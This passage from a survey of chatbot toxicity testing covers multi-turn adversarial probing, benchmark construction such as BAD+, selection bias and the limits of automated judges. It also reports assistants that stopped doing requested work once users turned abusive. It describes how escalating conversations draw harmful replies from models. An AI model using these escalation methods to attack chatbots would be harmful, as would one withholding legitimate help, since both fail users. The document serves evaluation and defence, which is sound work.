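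Recent work has found a similar effect for harmful requests in general. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a simulated user pursued a harmful goal over several turns, building each message on the assistant's earlier replies. All three assistants tested gave answers that were much more harmful than when a single message contained the whole request. *SafeMT* (2025) reports that attacks on 17 models that accept images also succeeded more often in longer dialogues.

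### Two models in conversation

When Perez and colleagues ran conversations between their probe generator and Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a program added each message and reply to the generator's prompt, so the next message could respond to what the chatbot had just written. Each side wrote up to eight messages, although the generator ended a quarter of the conversations early. The researchers ran 4,000 conversations with each of four methods:

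- The zero-shot prompt described a user who subtly tries to provoke the chatbot without being too toxic himself.
- A variant used the same prompt but took its opening message from the zero-shot questions generated earlier.
- The few-shot prompt added two example dialogues from BAD, drawn from 85 in which the bot had given at least seven offensive replies.
- For comparison, a non-adversarial method gave the generator the chatbot's own instructions.

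With all the adversarial methods, offensive replies tended to become more common over a conversation. With all four methods, the chance of an offensive reply also rose as the number of offensive replies immediately before it increased from one to seven. The paper plots these rates, but its text does not give the percentages. Perez and colleagues conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, and that it is important to stop such dialogues as soon as possible.

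The link between successive replies could arise even if no reply affected the next. In an invented example, 10% of conversations are on subjects that draw offensive replies half the time, and the other 90% have a rate of 2%. The overall rate is 6.8%. But an offensive reply is a sign that the conversation is on one of the bad subjects, so the chance that the next reply is also offensive is

(0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.02²) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 37%

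After two offensive replies in a row, it is 49%.

This kind of sorting can't explain why the rate rose from turn to turn across all conversations, but the generator may have become more hostile over time. To test whether an offensive reply causes later ones, a tester could replace it with a civil reply, continue the conversation from both versions, and compare the results. Ending the conversation is sound advice whether or not it does, because that prevents further offensive replies. Deleting the offensive reply from the history and continuing would help only if that reply was part of the cause.

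### The multi-turn ToxicChat

Chen and colleagues trained a probe generator specifically for conversations, called ToxicChat (unrelated to the dataset of that name). They fine-tuned the medium-sized DialoGPT on 1,000 artificial dialogues, each made of ten sentences from unrelated online comments. A program sorted the comments into ten bands by toxicity and built each dialogue by taking one sentence from each band, mildest first. This let the generator see examples from which it could learn to imitate a conversation that grows steadily more toxic.

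In five-turn conversations with another copy of the same DialoGPT model, this generator drew at least one toxic reply 42% of the time, compared with 10% for a version trained on sentences in random order. Another version, trained on dialogues that alternated non-toxic messages with toxic replies, both in order of rising toxicity, succeeded in 37% of conversations. Its messages had an average toxicity of 0.19, compared with 0.36 for the first generator. Both drew a toxic reply to a non-toxic message in 13% of conversations, but the alternating version seems the better choice for testing harmless-looking input because its messages were much milder.

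The researchers also took 205 sentences that had provoked toxic replies during 500 conversations and used each to open a new one. Only 37 drew a toxic reply again. Chen and colleagues conclude that single-message tests miss the other 82%. That figure probably overstates the effect of the conversation, because some of the sentences would also have failed to provoke a toxic reply if repeated in the same conversation. Replaying each sentence with its original history would show how many.

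The next table shows results for three other chatbots, all long out of date, from 100 five-turn conversations per combination. The figures in brackets include only conversations in which a non-toxic message received a toxic reply.

| Source of messages | BlenderBot-small | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat with the selected openings | 67% (11%) | 34% (10%) | 65% (12%) |
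| Adversarial messages from BAD | 15% (4%) | 10% (7%) | 17% (12%) |
| Openly offensive messages | 76% (10%) | 24% (4%) | 3% (6%) |
| Ordinary conversation | 0% (0%) | 2% (2%) | 0–2% (0–2%) |

(The 3% and 6% for DialoGPT-large can't both be right, because the bracketed conversations are part of the total.)

Openly offensive messages did better than ToxicChat on BlenderBot-small, although Chen and colleagues claim that ToxicChat outperforms all the baselines. ToxicChat's messages were fairly toxic, with average toxicity scores between 0.46 and 0.49, and most of its successes disappear when only non-toxic messages count. Its remaining lead over BAD is at most seven percentage points, which could be chance with 100 conversations each.

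Each conversation also used up to five replies from the target. ToxicBuddy, the single-message generator described earlier, was not among the baselines. In its own study, 6.67% of its probes were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply from BlenderBot-large. The chance that five such probes, each sent in a new chat, include at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0667)⁵ ≈ 29%

That is almost three times ToxicChat's 10% for the same number of replies. The two studies may have differed in other ways, but these figures don't support the claim that conversations find non-toxic-to-toxic cases more efficiently.

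### Tests of recent assistants

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. For each of 1,300 settings, it received a personality, a situation and a specific harmful behaviour to provoke, while the model under test received only its own character and the conversation. The researchers ran every setting as separate conversations of four different lengths. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then judged from each whole conversation whether the behaviour had occurred. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which it had.

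| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49 | 6.98 | 8.21 | 8.12 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 |
| Average of all ten models | 9.80 | 19.71 | 25.08 | 28.14 |

In a one-turn test, MiniMax-M3 would have ranked as slightly safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but over seven turns it failed more than twice as often.

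These failure rates cover 13 equally weighted categories, of which only verbal abuse and hate speech concern toxic replies. The others include misinformation and infidelity to the user, and infidelity alone accounts for more than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's average failure rate. The rates also depend on the simulated user. In a smaller test with three target models, the overall rate was 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.13% with GPT-4o mini. Liao and colleagues chose the more provocative of the two for the main experiment, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures.

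In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) gave ChatGPT 4.0, since superseded, real disputes turn by turn. They asked it for the most plausible response to the latest message, according to Desmarais (2026) in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*. Its replies became more hostile as the disputes escalated, and eventually included insults and threats, although N1's *ChatGPT psovao i prijetio* reports that they were less impolite than the people's. Continuing a human quarrel realistically is a different task from answering an angry user. Dan McIntyre, who has studied how ChatGPT recognises impoliteness, similarly doubted in Ta Nea's *Λίγα με το ChatGPT γιατί ξέρει ποιος είσαι και πού... μένεις* (2026) that it would use such language outside these tightly defined conditions.

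*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether assistants end a conversation when the user is abusive. In 384 conversations with eight assistants, a scripted user asked for harmless help, such as with code, and became more abusive over five turns. No assistant declared the conversation over in the first three turns. In the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 24 of 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four assistants never did. Claude Fable 5 always remained available, but it did any of the requested work in only 7 of its 48 final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

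Guey and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were toxic, so their results do not show which response is safest. Perez and colleagues also recommended stopping for a different reason: the chatbot had become offensive. A system that ends a conversation whenever the user is rude will cut off some people the chatbot would have answered politely.

### Risk per turn and risk per conversation

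Suppose that a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a toxic reply in each turn. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one toxic reply in ten turns is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Turns in a conversation are not independent, because they share a user, a subject and a history. If the average risk of a toxic reply is 2% per turn, the risk over a ten-turn conversation could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. It is 2% if the same conversations go wrong in every turn and the others never do, and 20% if no conversation contains more than one toxic reply.

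A formula that doesn't assume independence is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

where hᵢ is the chance of a toxic reply in turn i, given that there has been none before. Liao and colleagues report when failures of all kinds first occurred in their seven-turn conversations, which makes it possible to estimate these chances. The risk was about 4.6% in turn 1, 6.1% per turn in turns 2 and 3, 4.7% in turns 4 and 5, and 3.0% in turns 6 and 7. The early rise fits the idea that conversations drift. The later fall probably reflects sorting, since the conversations that are still safe after five turns tend to involve safer models or less provocative situations.

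A constant, independent risk of 4.6% per turn would produce failures in 28.2% of seven-turn conversations, almost exactly the observed 28.14%. The match is a coincidence, because the rise and the fall in risk cancel out. Assuming the 9.80% rate for one-turn conversations at every turn would instead give 51%. The first turn of a long conversation was about half as likely to fail as a one-turn conversation, perhaps because the simulated user began more gently when it had more turns left.

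Toxicity rates in real conversations are also higher per conversation than per reply. Yan and colleagues found that 3.0% to 5.8% of the shared conversations they analysed contained toxic replies, depending on the classifier, while 1.6% to 3.2% of individual replies were toxic.

### Choosing the length, the scoring and the budget

Of the seven-turn conversations that failed, only 16% first failed in turn 1, and another 16% first failed in turn 6 or 7. Three turns would have caught 56% of the failures. Longer tests find more failures, but Chen and colleagues stopped at five turns because older chatbots tended to repeat themselves in long chats.

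Scoring each reply shows when a conversation went wrong, which a developer needs to know to decide when to stop it. But false positives accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of ten-turn conversations with a chatbot that is never toxic. A judge that reads the whole conversation makes one decision and can detect a pattern that no single reply reveals. Liao and colleagues also asked their judge to cite the offending turns. On 390 conversations, its safe and unsafe labels agreed closely with people's (κ = 0.95). Agreement was lower on conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.79), which rarely failed.

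A language-model judge can also make toxicity appear to rise when it does not. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared labels from human raters and Anthropic's Haiku model on threads of news comments. With each level of reply, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points by the human labels but rose by 0.93 points by Haiku's, mostly because Haiku wrongly flagged more comments deeper in the thread. People wrote those comments, so the bias may be different for chatbot replies. Still, a tester who wants to measure escalation should have people label replies from both early and late turns.

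To compare single messages with conversations fairly, a tester should allow the same number of target replies for each. The seven-turn test used about 9,100 replies per model and found failures in an average of about 366 conversations. At the one-turn rate of 9.80%, 9,100 single messages would have produced about 890 failures. Many would have been repeats, because the tester would have had to use each of the 1,300 settings seven times, and none would have depended on the chatbot's earlier replies. The tester can therefore divide the replies between single messages and conversations, and count the different faults that each finds. Conversations may still take more computation per reply, because the model has to process the whole history each time. Without stored intermediate results, a ten-turn conversation makes it process several times as much text as ten separate messages.

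## Turning probes into a benchmark

Probes from a generator need more work before they can serve as a benchmark. Some are near-copies of others, some succeeded once by luck, and some subjects appear far more often than others. A tester who wants a fixed set that other people can run on other chatbots would take these steps:

1. Pool probes from several generation methods and several target models.
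2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
3. Re-test the remaining probes on new replies.
4. Have people read a sample of the probes and replies.
5. Balance the categories.
6. Set aside some of the probes as a hidden test set.
7. Fix the classifier version, the sampling settings and the scoring rule.
8. Document all of this, including which models helped to select the probes.

BAD+, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2022, is a useful example because their paper gives the numbers for each stage. It also shows what can go wrong when testers skip a step.

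### How BAD+ grew to 122,692 contexts

Zhang and colleagues started with the 38,472 crowdworker messages from BAD whose success rates they had measured. They kept a message only if at least half of its ten replies from each of BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Plato2 were unsafe, which left 14,302 messages.

They then expanded the set by reverse generation. For each of the 14,302 messages, they picked one reply at random from each chatbot and generated a new context from it. Of the resulting 42,906 contexts, 22,069 (51%) passed the same test.

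There were now 36,371 contexts, but eight of the twelve categories had fewer than 3,000 each. To add to these, the researchers steered the model with category labels. They kept the new contexts that a classifier placed in the desired category and that passed the test on all three chatbots.

| Category | Contexts before | Share of output in the category | Share of those that passed | Contexts after |
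|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 145 | 19% | 24% | 3,544 |
| Drugs | 302 | 38% | 44% | 12,605 |
| Profanity | 512 | 30% | 82% | 15,770 |
| Not safe for work | 985 | 16% | 35% | 4,287 |
| Religion | 1,066 | 25% | 24% | 4,897 |
| Politics | 1,713 | 38% | 29% | 7,289 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,792 | 45% | 87% | 22,684 |
| Insult | 2,583 | 41% | 68% | 24,343 |

Multiplying the two shares gives the yield, which was about 4.6% (0.19 × 0.24) for medical contexts and 39% for sexually explicit ones. The 3,399 new medical contexts must therefore have taken about 75,000 attempts.

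Every category ended up with more than 3,000 contexts, but their sizes are still very unequal. Judging from the shares, each category got roughly 50,000 to 80,000 attempts, so the easiest categories grew the most. Insults, profanity and sexually explicit messages made up 13% of the 36,371 contexts but 51% of the finished BAD+. That probably explains why the average toxicity of the contexts rose from 0.47 for the original 14,302 to 0.57.

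About half of a chatbot's average score on BAD+ therefore reflects how it handles crude messages. A tester can avoid this by drawing the same number of contexts from each category, as Zhang and colleagues did for their own test set, or by reporting the twelve rates separately. A tester also needs to filter BAD+ before using it to test how chatbots handle harmless-looking input.

### Diversity and duplicates

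Distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences that are different, was 0.86 for the original 14,302 contexts and only 0.71 for BAD+. Most of this fall comes from the size of the set. In an invented example, each probe contains five four-word sequences. Four occur nowhere else, and one comes from a stock of 20 common openings. If all the openings occur, then

40 probes: (160 + 20) / 200 = 0.90

400 probes: (1,600 + 20) / 2,000 = 0.81

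The larger set's probes are just as varied, but its Distinct-4 score is lower because the new probes reuse the same openings. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew ten random samples of 14,302 contexts from BAD+. The samples' average Distinct-4 was 0.86, the same as for the original contexts. Self-BLEU, which compares each context with 1,000 others regardless of set size, was 0.25 for both sets.

These results are good evidence that BAD+ uses about as wide a range of common phrases as the original messages, but much weaker evidence that it contains few near-copies. Each sample held only 12% of BAD+, so a context with a single near-copy would seldom land in the same sample as that copy. Even if a fifth of all contexts had a near-copy, Distinct-4 for the samples would fall by only about 0.01. The 1,000 contexts used for Self-BLEU would include a given copy less than 1% of the time.

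Finding near-copies requires comparing every probe with every other. For a set the size of BAD+, that means about 7.5 billion pairs, which a computer can handle if it compares embedding vectors. People should first check the similarity threshold on some examples, especially questions that differ only in the group they name. Duplicates distort the score. If a benchmark of 1,000 probes contains 50 versions of one question, a developer can gain up to five percentage points by fixing the answer to that question alone.

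### Selection error

Any threshold lets through some probes that were lucky. Suppose that a chatbot replies unsafely to a certain context 40% of the time. The chance that at least five of ten replies are unsafe is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.37, summing over k from 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten replies. The context therefore passes about 37% of the time. When it does, its measured success rate averages 0.56, although its true rate is still 0.40.

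BAD+ used a stricter rule that required each context to pass on three chatbots. A context with a true rate of 0.4 on all three would pass only 5% of the time (0.37³). The rule also discards many good probes, since a context with a true rate of 0.6 on all three would fail 42% of the time.

The reported success rates for BAD+ are 0.80 for BlenderBot, 0.78 for DialoGPT and 0.83 for Plato2. Zhang and colleagues do not report a second round of sampling, so these rates are probably a little too high. How much too high depends on the distribution of the true rates. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the contexts that passed a 5-of-10 test on one chatbot would average 0.75 in the test and 0.71 on new replies. An error of this size doesn't change the finding that BAD+ provokes these chatbots very often, but the rates for individual contexts near the threshold could be off by much more.

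The tester can correct the inflated scores by scoring the selected probes again on fresh replies and reporting only the second score. Rescoring a random sample of about 1,000 probes is enough to correct the average for a whole benchmark. If the tester also discards probes that score low the second time, the second scores of the remaining probes will also be too high, and the tester will need to score them a third time.

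### Checking by hand

Re-testing a probe on fresh replies does not correct the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier always flags a certain kind of harmless reply, a probe that draws such replies will pass every re-test. People therefore need to read the probes and some of the replies.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had used as harmful requests. Some of the prompts in the adult content category asked for ordinary information, such as tips for using dating apps. Complying with the prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy in only one case out of ten. The earlier study had treated compliance with these prompts as a sign that models were unsafe. A toxicity benchmark that claims to contain harmless-looking probes needs a similar check, because a classifier can miss veiled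 hostility in them.

Selecting hard examples also tends to select ones that people disagree about. Phang, Chen and colleagues found this in two language-understanding datasets with labels from five annotators per example (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). When they removed the examples that were easy for a model, annotators agreed less on the rest, and agreement fell further when they used stronger models for the filtering. The remaining examples could have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

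Some probes may remain in a toxicity benchmark because their replies are borderline. A majority vote would hide this, so testers should keep every annotator's label. Hartmann and colleagues similarly want toxicity scores to reflect how much people agree rather than how confident a model is.

### Fixing the split, the settings and the classifier

A hidden test set is useful only if it differs from the public set. In BAD+, up to three contexts in the first round of generation came from replies to the same original message, and they may resemble it or each other. A random split would put many related contexts in different sets, so the tester should keep each original message and everything generated from it in the same set.

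A benchmark also needs a fixed scoring rule. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack on Llama 2 and 31% for another. The study sampled 392 replies to each prompt for the first attack and judged the most promising one, but sampled only one reply for the second. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison is little evidence of which attack is better.

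The same rule can make a model's settings look more important than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings and drew 49 replies from each. The average success rate per reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose with the temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

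A benchmark should therefore specify the number of replies, how to combine their scores, their maximum length and all the sampling settings. Saglam and Kalogerias, for example, generated 20 tokens at a temperature of 0.1. Newer models also let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests for an update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use of the model is at that level.

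After Perspective API closes, testers will still be able to use BAD+ with another classifier, but they won't be able to reproduce BAD+'s published rates. The benchmark's documentation should also record the classifier's limits. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which Jigsaw's documentation did not mention, so it could miss an insult late in a long reply. Hartmann and colleagues recommend following lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source testing program whose contributors give a test a new version number whenever a change makes its results incompatible with earlier ones.

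### What a score on selected probes means

A score on a benchmark of selected probes is the failure rate under hard inputs. It can be far higher than the rate in ordinary use. Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's messages resemble the probes and draw toxic replies 60% of the time, while the other messages do so 0.05% of the time. The overall rate is

0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0011

or 0.11%, although the benchmark score is 60%. If the developer halves the benchmark score, the overall rate falls only to about 0.08%.

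To measure how often a chatbot gives toxic replies in ordinary use, testers need a large comparison set of random messages from real use, because at a rate of 0.11% a thousand messages would produce only about one toxic reply. This makes hard probes useful for finding faults, provided that testers report the rate on probes separately from the rate on random messages.

Weighting the categories by how often they occur in real conversations helps if a benchmark contains too many insults and too few medical questions. But a weighted score on BAD+ still does not measure how often a chatbot replies unsafely in ordinary conversation, because the medical contexts in BAD+ are the ones that provoked unsafe replies, not typical medical questions.

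A chatbot that refuses everything would score as safe on a benchmark of hard probes. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also test whether their models refuse harmless requests. A tester could do the same with civil questions on the subjects the probes cover.

### Bias against the models used for selection

Suppose two equally safe chatbots, A and B, each reply toxically to 100 of the same 1,000 questions, and 20 of those questions draw toxic replies from both. A benchmark made of the 100 questions that A failed would give A a failure rate of 100% and B a rate of 20%.

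Phang and colleagues measured this effect with AFLite, a method that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the examples and removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models and then tested all 18 on what remained. In one dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about a third. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

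The rankings changed with the model used for filtering. Some of that instability was probably noise, because the scores on the filtered sets were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank. But there was also a consistent bias, as nearly every model dropped in the ranking when researchers filtered the data with a model built on the same pretrained version, and none rose. These experiments did not involve toxicity, but many chatbots share a pretrained model, so a probe set selected on one chatbot could also be unfair to others built on the same pretrained model. The drop in toxicity when Shelar and Desell moved ToxSearch's prompts from Llama 3.1 8B to six other models fits this pattern.

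Pooling failures from many models makes the selection less dependent on any one of them, but it favors models that did not contribute to the pool. In the example above, a pool of A's and B's failures would contain 180 questions, and each chatbot would fail on 100 of them, or 56%. A third chatbot C that is just as safe, and shares 20 failures with each of the others but none with both, would fail on only 40, or 22%. Testing each model only on probes that came from other models is fairer. A would then fail on 20% of B's questions, B on 20% of A's, and C on 20% of either set.

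BAD+ has a different problem because each context had to succeed on all three chatbots. This rule pushed their rates close together, so the small gaps between 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 are very weak evidence of which chatbot was safest. A fourth chatbot will tend to look better than these three even if it is no safer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with two older models on prompts that OpenAI's attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the older models' lower refusal rates are expected for that reason. Astra may well be safer, but this comparison would favour it even if it were not. The prompts concern biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, not insults.

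Even a fairly selected benchmark can favour one model if the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has 76% recall and a 16% false-positive rate on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers should check the judge's errors separately for every model they rank.

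### Fixed benchmarks and fresh probing

A tester can run a probe generator against each new model instead of reusing a fixed set of probes. This avoids giving a model an advantage just because the probes came from older ones, but it makes results harder to compare. A chatbot may look worse because the tester used a better generator or made more attempts. Results also vary by chance. Four runs by Hong and colleagues against the same model found between 11 and 8,395 successful probes.

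For a fair comparison, the tester must use the same generator, judge and number of attempts for every model, and repeat the search several times. OpenAI makes the number of attempts explicit in its multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra by reporting how often the model stays safe through all n attacks, for different values of n.

Fixed benchmarks become less useful over time because developers correct the failures they cover and people invent new insults and coded terms. Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, gave harmless responses to 98.76% of the requests that broke Anthropic's usage policy, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Anthropic had replaced a few of the test prompts since the previous release. In another system card, it included harder experimental tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changes in how people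 try to misuse its models.

When a benchmark's prompts change, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the tester reruns the old models on the new prompts. OpenAI reruns old models for its system cards and warns readers not to compare scores between cards. Outside researchers can't always do the same, because companies withdraw old models.

A public benchmark can leak into training data. A tester can check for this by comparing scores on its public and hidden parts. If a chatbot fails on 5% of 1,000 public probes and 20% of 1,000 similar hidden ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But testing a commercial chatbot exposes the hidden probes to the company that runs it. Freshly generated probes avoid this problem, but the chatbot may have been trained against the same generator. For this reason, OpenAI took half of the fixed jailbreak prompts in its Astra tests from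 an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

The people who build a fixed benchmark do most of the work. Judging by the published yields, Zhang and colleagues tested about 240,000 contexts with 30 replies each, or roughly seven million replies. Someone testing another chatbot can take 3,000 of the contexts, sample one reply to each, and estimate the average rate to within about one percentage point. Fresh probing has to be repeated for every model, but it can require fairly few replies. A hundred EvoTox searches, for example, need only 5,000.

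A small fixed set is therefore better for comparing versions of a chatbot, while fresh probing is better for finding faults nobody has recorded yet. A tester can add these faults to the next version of the set.

### Recent benchmarks with toxic or hateful prompts

Researchers still reuse older machine-written data. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) took prompts from ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset of 274,000 such statements about 13 minority groups. The statements avoid slurs and express prejudice in polite or coded language, so they test how models respond to veiled prejudice, which the more explicit web text in RealToxicityPrompts mostly does not test.

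Some newer projects generate hateful text by having a model write as different simulated people. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) uses such personas to create harmful content for evaluation, and *PersonaHate* (2026) uses them to create data for hate-speech analysis. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) revisits a benchmark that tests hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. Unlike a probe set, a detector benchmark measures whether software recognises hateful text rather than whether a chatbot produces it.

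Other researchers select the hardest prompts from existing sets. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) used about 1,199 of the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, along with about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts that were highly likely to draw toxic text. PolygloToxicityPrompts has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes them as naturally occurring web text averaging about 400 tokens. They are much longer than most chatbot messages, and a model may not respond to them as it would to a question.

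*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tests models in Singapore's low-resource languages, which have relatively little training data. One task involves toxic conversations and another asks for toxic tweets, and GPT-4o mini labels the output as hateful or not. In a third task, models fill in blanks in hateful statements. Refusing or answering "I am not sure" counts as neutral.

Translating an English benchmark is not enough to test other languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists four ways in which multilingual tests can differ:

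- whether a message uses one language or mixes several
- whether it uses the standard script, or mixes scripts or spells words in another alphabet
- whether it goes to the model directly or through a translation
- whether the harm is recognisable everywhere or depends on local culture.

A translated probe set mainly covers direct messages in one language and one script, and it will miss insults specific to the local culture. A generator that writes in the target language could fill some of these gaps, but native speakers would need to check its probes and the judge's labels.

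### Hate and harassment in system cards

Developers publish some results on hateful output in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's November 2025 card for GPT-5.1 gives the share of difficult test conversations in which the output did not break the company's policy. The table instead shows the share in which it did.

| Model | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 18.5% | 11.7% |
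| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 Instant (October 2025) | 25.5% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 16.4% | 10.3% |

OpenAI called the higher rates for GPT-5.1 Thinking "light regressions" and said it was working on improvements. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than its predecessor in both categories. The October rates differ from the 29% and 15% that OpenAI reported elsewhere for an October version of GPT-5, possibly because the categories or tests were not the same.

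In the 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. Astra scored lower for hate on requests that combine text and images, but OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant. The text tests again use conversations that earlier models handled badly and omit the finished product's additional safeguards, so they don't measure how often users see hateful replies or how Astra compares with another company's model.

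Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in tests covering its usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety and bias. A combined result could hide a change in hateful replies, because the policy covers many other things. Separate rates for insults, threats and attacks on particular groups would be more useful to someone choosing a chatbot for the public.

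### Publishing effective probes

The main argument for publishing probes is that other people can check the results. They can find mislabelled items, test a chatbot whose developer has not tested it, and see whether a claimed improvement is real. Small developers can also use tests they could not afford to build. Zhang and colleagues released BAD+ and the code for reverse generation.

They also warned that people could abuse the method to attack deployed chatbots, and advised developers to run classifiers on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Attackers can reuse published probes, and people can train a hateful model on hateful datasets. The fine-tuning experiment with BAD in *Optimus* illustrates this risk, but it also supports publication, since the researchers used it to develop a defence.

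Some probes are more harmful to publish than others. Many contexts in BAD+ would give an attacker little help, because they are crude messages that anyone could write and they worked on small chatbots from 2022 or earlier. It is more dangerous to publish a set of innocent-looking messages that reliably make a popular current chatbot insult a minority, because a filter on users' messages would let them through. The tester should tell the developer about such messages before publishing them and allow time for a fix.

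Testers can also publish the code, the categories, the settings and a few mild examples, and give the full set only to researchers who apply for it. This limits both abuse and leakage, but whoever controls access also decides who can check the results. Hartmann and colleagues published their archive of Perspective scores with record identifiers instead of the texts. Users have to retrieve the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

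### Protecting annotators

People who check a toxicity benchmark have to read a lot of abuse, so the tester should calculate how much reading is necessary. Collecting one reply from each chatbot to every context in BAD+ would produce about 368,000 replies, which would take one person more than 1,500 hours to read at 15 seconds each. A random sample of 1,000 replies takes about four hours and is enough to estimate an accuracy of 86% to within about two percentage points, at 95% confidence. The tester can spend the remaining effort on rare categories and on replies where automatic judges disagree.

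Annotators should know what kind of text they will see before they accept the work, and be able to skip items or stop without losing pay. Short sessions and access to psychological support are sensible for longer projects. Researchers who later use the data also need some protection. For example, the Allen Institute for AI's page on RealToxicityPrompts labels its sample outputs as safe for work and warns that toxic ones may be upsetting.

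Annotators from groups targeted by hateful text may recognise insults that others miss, but they then have to read abuse about themselves. Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity and researchers to publish information about the annotators. They acknowledge that this means holding more personal data about people who could be badly hurt by its misuse. A tester can reduce that risk by publishing broad group totals and keeping individual details out of the released labels.

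## Using probes to make a model less toxic

A probe that draws a toxic reply gives the developer a specific failure to repair. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of a new colleague, and the chatbot answers with an insult. The developer could respond in several ways:

- fine-tune the chatbot on the same question with a safe reply
- train the chatbot to prefer the safe reply to the insult
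- find the text that taught the chatbot the insult, and remove or rewrite it
- leave the model as it is, and filter or steer its replies at run time.

### Safe replies and preference pairs

The first two repairs need a safe reply to each probe. *Optimus*, which protects chatbots from toxic conversations in their fine-tuning data, can replace every toxic reply with the same polite, evasive sentence, or have a safety-trained model write a sympathetic reply that fits the conversation. The evasive sentence takes almost no effort to produce, but a chatbot that learns it will be dull to talk to.

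Fine-tuning on safe replies does not tell the model which replies to avoid. *Optimus* therefore adds a round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), using each safe reply s and the toxic reply t it replaced. For a context x, training maximises

log σ( β · [ log(π(s | x) / π_ref(s | x)) − log(π(t | x) / π_ref(t | x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this round, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so σ gives 0.5. If training makes the safe reply twice as likely and the toxic one half as likely, the bracket equals log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, σ then gives 0.53, so training still pushes strongly to widen the gap between the two replies. Because only this gap counts, a model can also improve its score by making both replies less likely, as long as the probability of the toxic one falls by a larger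 factor.

The researchers report that this combination reduced toxicity even when the classifier used to find toxic conversations had lost up to 85% of its recall for one kind of toxicity. That would be useful after generative probing, because the toxicity classifier will have missed some failures. But they tested the method on contaminated training data, not on generated probes.

### Training DialoGPT on BAD+

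Zhang and colleagues used their probes to make DialoGPT less toxic by fine-tuning alone. They paired each context with a reply that changes the subject, for example by proposing to talk about Hollywood. Xu and colleagues had introduced this method with BAD. The new subjects came from a list of Wikipedia topics automatically classified as safe. To preserve ordinary conversation, they mixed in friendly dialogues from Blended Skill Talk in a 4:1 ratio.

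BAD+ reduced unsafe replies more than BAD did with the same number of training contexts, and using more of BAD+ reduced them further. The advantage was larger in the five categories with the fewest contexts in BAD, which include drugs, religion and medical subjects. The test set had equal numbers of contexts from all twelve categories, which favoured a training set that covered the rare categories well.

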